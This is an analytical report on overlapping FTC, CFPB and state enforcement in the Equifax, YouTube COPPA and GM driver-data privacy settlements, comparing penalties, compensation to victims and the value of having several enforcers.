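At the press conference, FTC chairman Joseph Simons complained that the CFPB and the states had obtained civil penalties and "the FTC could not", as Millar and Marshall recount in a law firm's blog. All of them were acting on the same breach and much the same evidence, so the case is about as clean a test of their legal powers as enforcement produces.

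The FTC had a say in Equifax's security duties. The company had to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years, in addition to the usual security program and outside assessments. The FTC could approve or reject the assessor. Equifax also had to update the agency every year on the consumer claims process, according to JD Supra.

Massachusetts and Indiana did not take part in the joint settlement with Equifax. Massachusetts had already sued within two weeks after Equifax announced the data breach. Both states settled separately in April 2020, Massachusetts for $18.2 million and Indiana for $19.5 million. These settlements came to between $2.60 and $2.90 per resident, compared with an average of about 55 cents for the jurisdictions that settled together.

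Massachusetts and Indiana, the two holdouts, could bargain for money without leaving their residents exposed because the others had already secured the nationwide security program. Their success is therefore a weaker argument for going alone than it seems. If all 50 states had held out, Equifax would have had much less reason to agree to a nationwide program in 2019.

### What the victims received

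People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash instead of the free monitoring. But the settlement set aside only $31 million for those payments, enough to pay the full amount to 248,000 of the 147 million people affected. Nine days after announcing the deal, the FTC warned that claimants would get far less and urged them to take the monitoring. The first payments went out in December 2022, more than five years after the breach, and many people got only a few dollars.

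Victims who documented their losses could claim more, up to $20,000. Everyone could get six extra free credit reports a year for seven years.

According to IAPP, FTC official Maneesha Mithal said the agency had wanted enough money to compensate consumers while leaving Equifax enough to improve its security. If a company will pay only so much in total, any penalty an authority collects may reduce what victims receive. Governments got $275 million of the first $575 million. Adding the CFPB's $100 million alone to the cash pool would have more than quadrupled it.

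### YouTube and children's data

In September 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general filed a joint complaint against Google and its subsidiary YouTube. They alleged that YouTube had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent and used it to target advertisements. The companies agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York, according to the FTC.

Inside Privacy noted that the total was almost 30 times the previous record COPPA penalty. The total also equaled about nine hours of Google's revenue that year. New York, with about 6 percent of the country's population, got 20 percent of the money. The other 49 states got none, though the product changes covered their children too.

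Next TV reported that the FTC approved the deal 3–2, with the two Democrats arguing that the penalty was too small. New York's involvement did not resolve that objection, because the state had signed the same deal. A second authority that joins a case adds staff and legal powers, but it can better check a weak settlement if it keeps its own claims.

YouTube had to build a system for channel owners to mark videos made for children, and had to tell them that such videos might fall under COPPA. In *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy*, Collins thought these duties probably mattered more than the money, and noted that some went beyond what COPPA requires.

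YouTube then took two steps that the settlement did not require, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It used an algorithm to look for mislabeled videos, and it removed some features for viewers of children's videos.

The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group that campaigns on children's privacy, objected that Google had shifted the burden of its own violation onto video creators. The objection is fair about who bears the risk of a mistake, but the labels also gave the FTC something it could check. In September 2025, Disney agreed to pay $10 million after the agency alleged that it had failed to mark some of its YouTube videos as made for children.

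### What happened to children's videos

Garrett Johnson, Tesary Lin, James Cooper and Liang Zhong measured the effect on the videos themselves in *COPPAcalypse?*. They followed 5,066 top American channels before and after January 2020, when YouTube began limiting targeted ads, subscriber notifications, playlists and other personalization on children's content. Like the study of breach-notification laws, theirs uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes over time in children's channels with changes in other channels.

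| Outcome for children's channels | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Amount of content produced | Down 18% |
| Views | Down 20% |
| Share of content that was original | Down 9% |
| Manual captioning | Down 28% |
| Viewers' ratings | Down 9% |

Production and viewing also became more concentrated in the biggest children's channels. That makes sense if small channels had depended on personalized recommendations and notifications to find an audience.

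The direction of these results is believable, but their sizes are less certain. In a March 2024 draft, Johnson and colleagues had put the fall in production at 13 percent. Schools closed two months after the change, and the pandemic may have affected children's viewing differently from adults'. Some creators also switched to making videos for general audiences. If that raised output at the comparison channels, the gap would be larger than the real loss.

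These figures also don't reflect the effects of the FTC's order alone, because the study measures everything YouTube did in January 2020, including the viewer restrictions it chose to add. A narrower response might have protected children's data and done less damage to children's videos.

The study doesn't estimate how much less tracking benefited children or their parents, and many parents would be happy with 20 percent fewer views. It is much harder to see any benefit in fewer captions or less original content. Few enforcement actions get a follow-up this good, and an authority could make one easier by requiring a company to keep comparable data from before and after an order.

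### General Motors: who acted first

General Motors launched Smart Driver in 2015 as part of its OnStar service and promoted it as a way to drive more safely. The feature recorded hard braking, speeding, seat belt use and late-night trips. GM sold the data to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis, which turned it into driver ratings for insurers, according to *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Oregon's complaint.

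Most drivers signed up at a dealership, where GM paid staff incentives tied to enrollment. The states allege that staff often accepted the terms on customers' behalf, and that GM's apps showed more than 370,000 drivers as not enrolled while the company was selling their data (Richards, 2026, *GM, OnStar agree to $220M settlement over alleged sale of driver data*).

California's privacy agency announced an inquiry into connected cars in 2023 and began talking to GM, according to *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. GM continued to sell drivers' data. In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that insurers were getting drivers' data from carmakers and that some were raising premiums because of it. GM stopped sending data to both brokers within two weeks and ended Smart Driver in April.

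In July 2024 Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, both Democrats, asked the FTC to investigate. Their letter gave prices that other carmakers had disclosed to Wyden's staff. Honda had received about 26 cents per car and Hyundai about 61 cents. The FTC announced its case six months later, but it may already have been investigating when the letter arrived.

Texas moved faster than the FTC, opening an investigation in June 2024 and suing GM in August. Claims Journal's *Texas Sues GM for Allegedly Violating Drivers’ Privacy* (2024) reported that the case covered more than 1.8 million Texas drivers, although the Texas Attorney General's Office said over 1.5 million. The state wanted civil penalties and the destruction of the data, according to Quartz. Arkansas and Nebraska also sued GM in 2025.

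The FTC proposed its order in January 2025, days before the change of administration. Three Democrats voted for it, and the two Republicans, Ferguson and Holyoak, were absent, according to the FTC. With Ferguson as chairman, the agency made the order final a year later by a vote of 2–0, so the case survived the change of party, unlike *Rytr*.

### Three settlements over the same data

California settled with GM in May 2026, and a coalition of 36 attorneys general followed in October.

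| | FTC, January 2026 | California, May 2026 | 36 attorneys general, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | $12.75 million | $220 million |
| Sales to companies that compile consumer reports | Banned for five years | Banned for five years | Only with express consent |
| Data GM already had | Deleted if the driver asks | Deleted within 180 days, with exceptions, unless the driver agrees otherwise | Older data deleted, with exceptions, unless the driver agrees otherwise |
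| Outside scrutiny | Reports to the FTC | Privacy assessments sent to the state | Regular internal and external assessments |

*Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, adds that GM must train and oversee its dealers. Most of the enrollments happened at dealerships. The states' rule on old data is also stronger than the FTC's because it protects drivers who never learn that they could have asked for deletion.

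The $220 million GM will pay the coalition far exceeds the little more than $20 million it made from selling the data to the two brokers, though it equals only about ten hours of the company's revenue. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million, so GM earned roughly $2 per driver and will pay about $21.

The second comparison matters more to a manager deciding whether to start a sideline like this. Even if all of the $20 million was profit, having to pay the states $233 million if caught means the sideline would lose money on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 9 percent. Under the FTC's order alone, GM could have kept everything it earned. The threat of a penalty for later breaking the order doesn't deter a company that hasn't been caught yet.

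California got about 32 cents per resident, while Oregon, which led the coalition with Washington, got more than $2.40. One possible reason is that California's investigation found no drivers who had paid higher premiums. California law already barred insurers from using driving data to set rates. That law probably did more for California drivers than any of the three settlements did for drivers elsewhere.

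None of the settlements pays drivers whose premiums went up. A nationwide class action is still pending, according to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026), and in April a federal judge let the drivers' contract claim go ahead. GM argues that its terms allowed the sharing. It admitted no wrongdoing in the October settlement, which a spokesperson said concerned "a product we ended in 2024", as quoted in KIRO 7's *General Motors to pay $220 million over claims it sold drivers’ data* (2026).

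### How the authorities share the work

In a 2022 law, Congress told the FTC to study its cooperation with the states, and the agency published the result in April 2024 as *Working Together to Protect Consumers*. The report describes a shared database of consumer complaints called Consumer Sentinel, exchanges of evidence and expertise, and investigations that the FTC and states run jointly or in parallel. The FTC can give a state material it obtained with a civil investigative demand if the state promises to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement.

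The agency also asked Congress to restore its power to get refunds, which it lost in *AMG*, and to let it seek civil penalties on its own. Until Congress agrees, joint cases with states partly make up for the missing powers. In 2022 the FTC and seven states accused Google and the radio company iHeartMedia of airing nearly 29,000 endorsements in which presenters promoted a phone they hadn't used. The FTC's orders banned such endorsements, and the states collected $9.4 million.

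The report is an agency's account of its own partnerships, and it relies on examples of cooperation that worked. It doesn't test whether joint cases end sooner or compensate more people than separate ones.

States also divide the work among themselves. In the GM case, Washington and Oregon led and Minnesota sat on an executive committee, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

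### Is a second enforcer worth the cost?

Duplicate investigations cost both the authorities and the company money. Suppose five authorities investigate the hypothetical chatbot company separately, and each investigation costs the company $4 million in legal fees and document searches, for a total of $20 million. If the authorities accept one shared set of documents and interview witnesses together, the total might fall to $6 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue can afford either, but a start-up might have to give in to a weak claim because it can't afford to answer it five times.

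Conflicting duties caused less trouble in these cases than companies tend to predict. The CFPB (2019) said the FTC's and the states' Equifax orders provided relief consistent with its own. The states' GM settlement seems to follow the FTC's order closely. Most of the settlement's duties end in January 2046, 20 years after the FTC's order became final, and its rule on old data covers anything from before January 16, 2025, the day the FTC announced its case. Where the terms differ, GM can comply with both by following the stricter one.

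A company that settles with one authority cannot be sure the matter is over, because the settlement rarely binds the others. GM waited nine months after its final FTC order to learn what most of the states would want.

Having a second enforcer helps most clearly when the first loses interest. In February 2018 Reuters reported that the CFPB, under acting director Mick Mulvaney, had pulled back from a full investigation of Equifax. The FTC and the states continued their investigations, and the CFPB, under a new director, joined the settlement in 2019. If the CFPB had been the only authority able to act, Equifax's victims might have had to rely on private lawsuits.

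Having several enforcers adds less protection when they fail for the same reasons. If each of two enforcers has an even chance of acting and they decide independently, at least one will act 75 percent of the time. If both are waiting for the same newspaper story, the figure stays close to 50 percent. Most of the action against GM came after one article, so having many enforcers probably helps more when some are politically reluctant to act than when none of them knows about the harm.

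When the company is large, that insurance is worth the extra legal bills. The authorities could reduce the waste by sharing evidence and using one assessor, while still deciding separately whether to sue and when to settle. They could also agree that injured people get paid before any government collects a penalty, which would have helped Equifax's victims more than a sixth free credit report.
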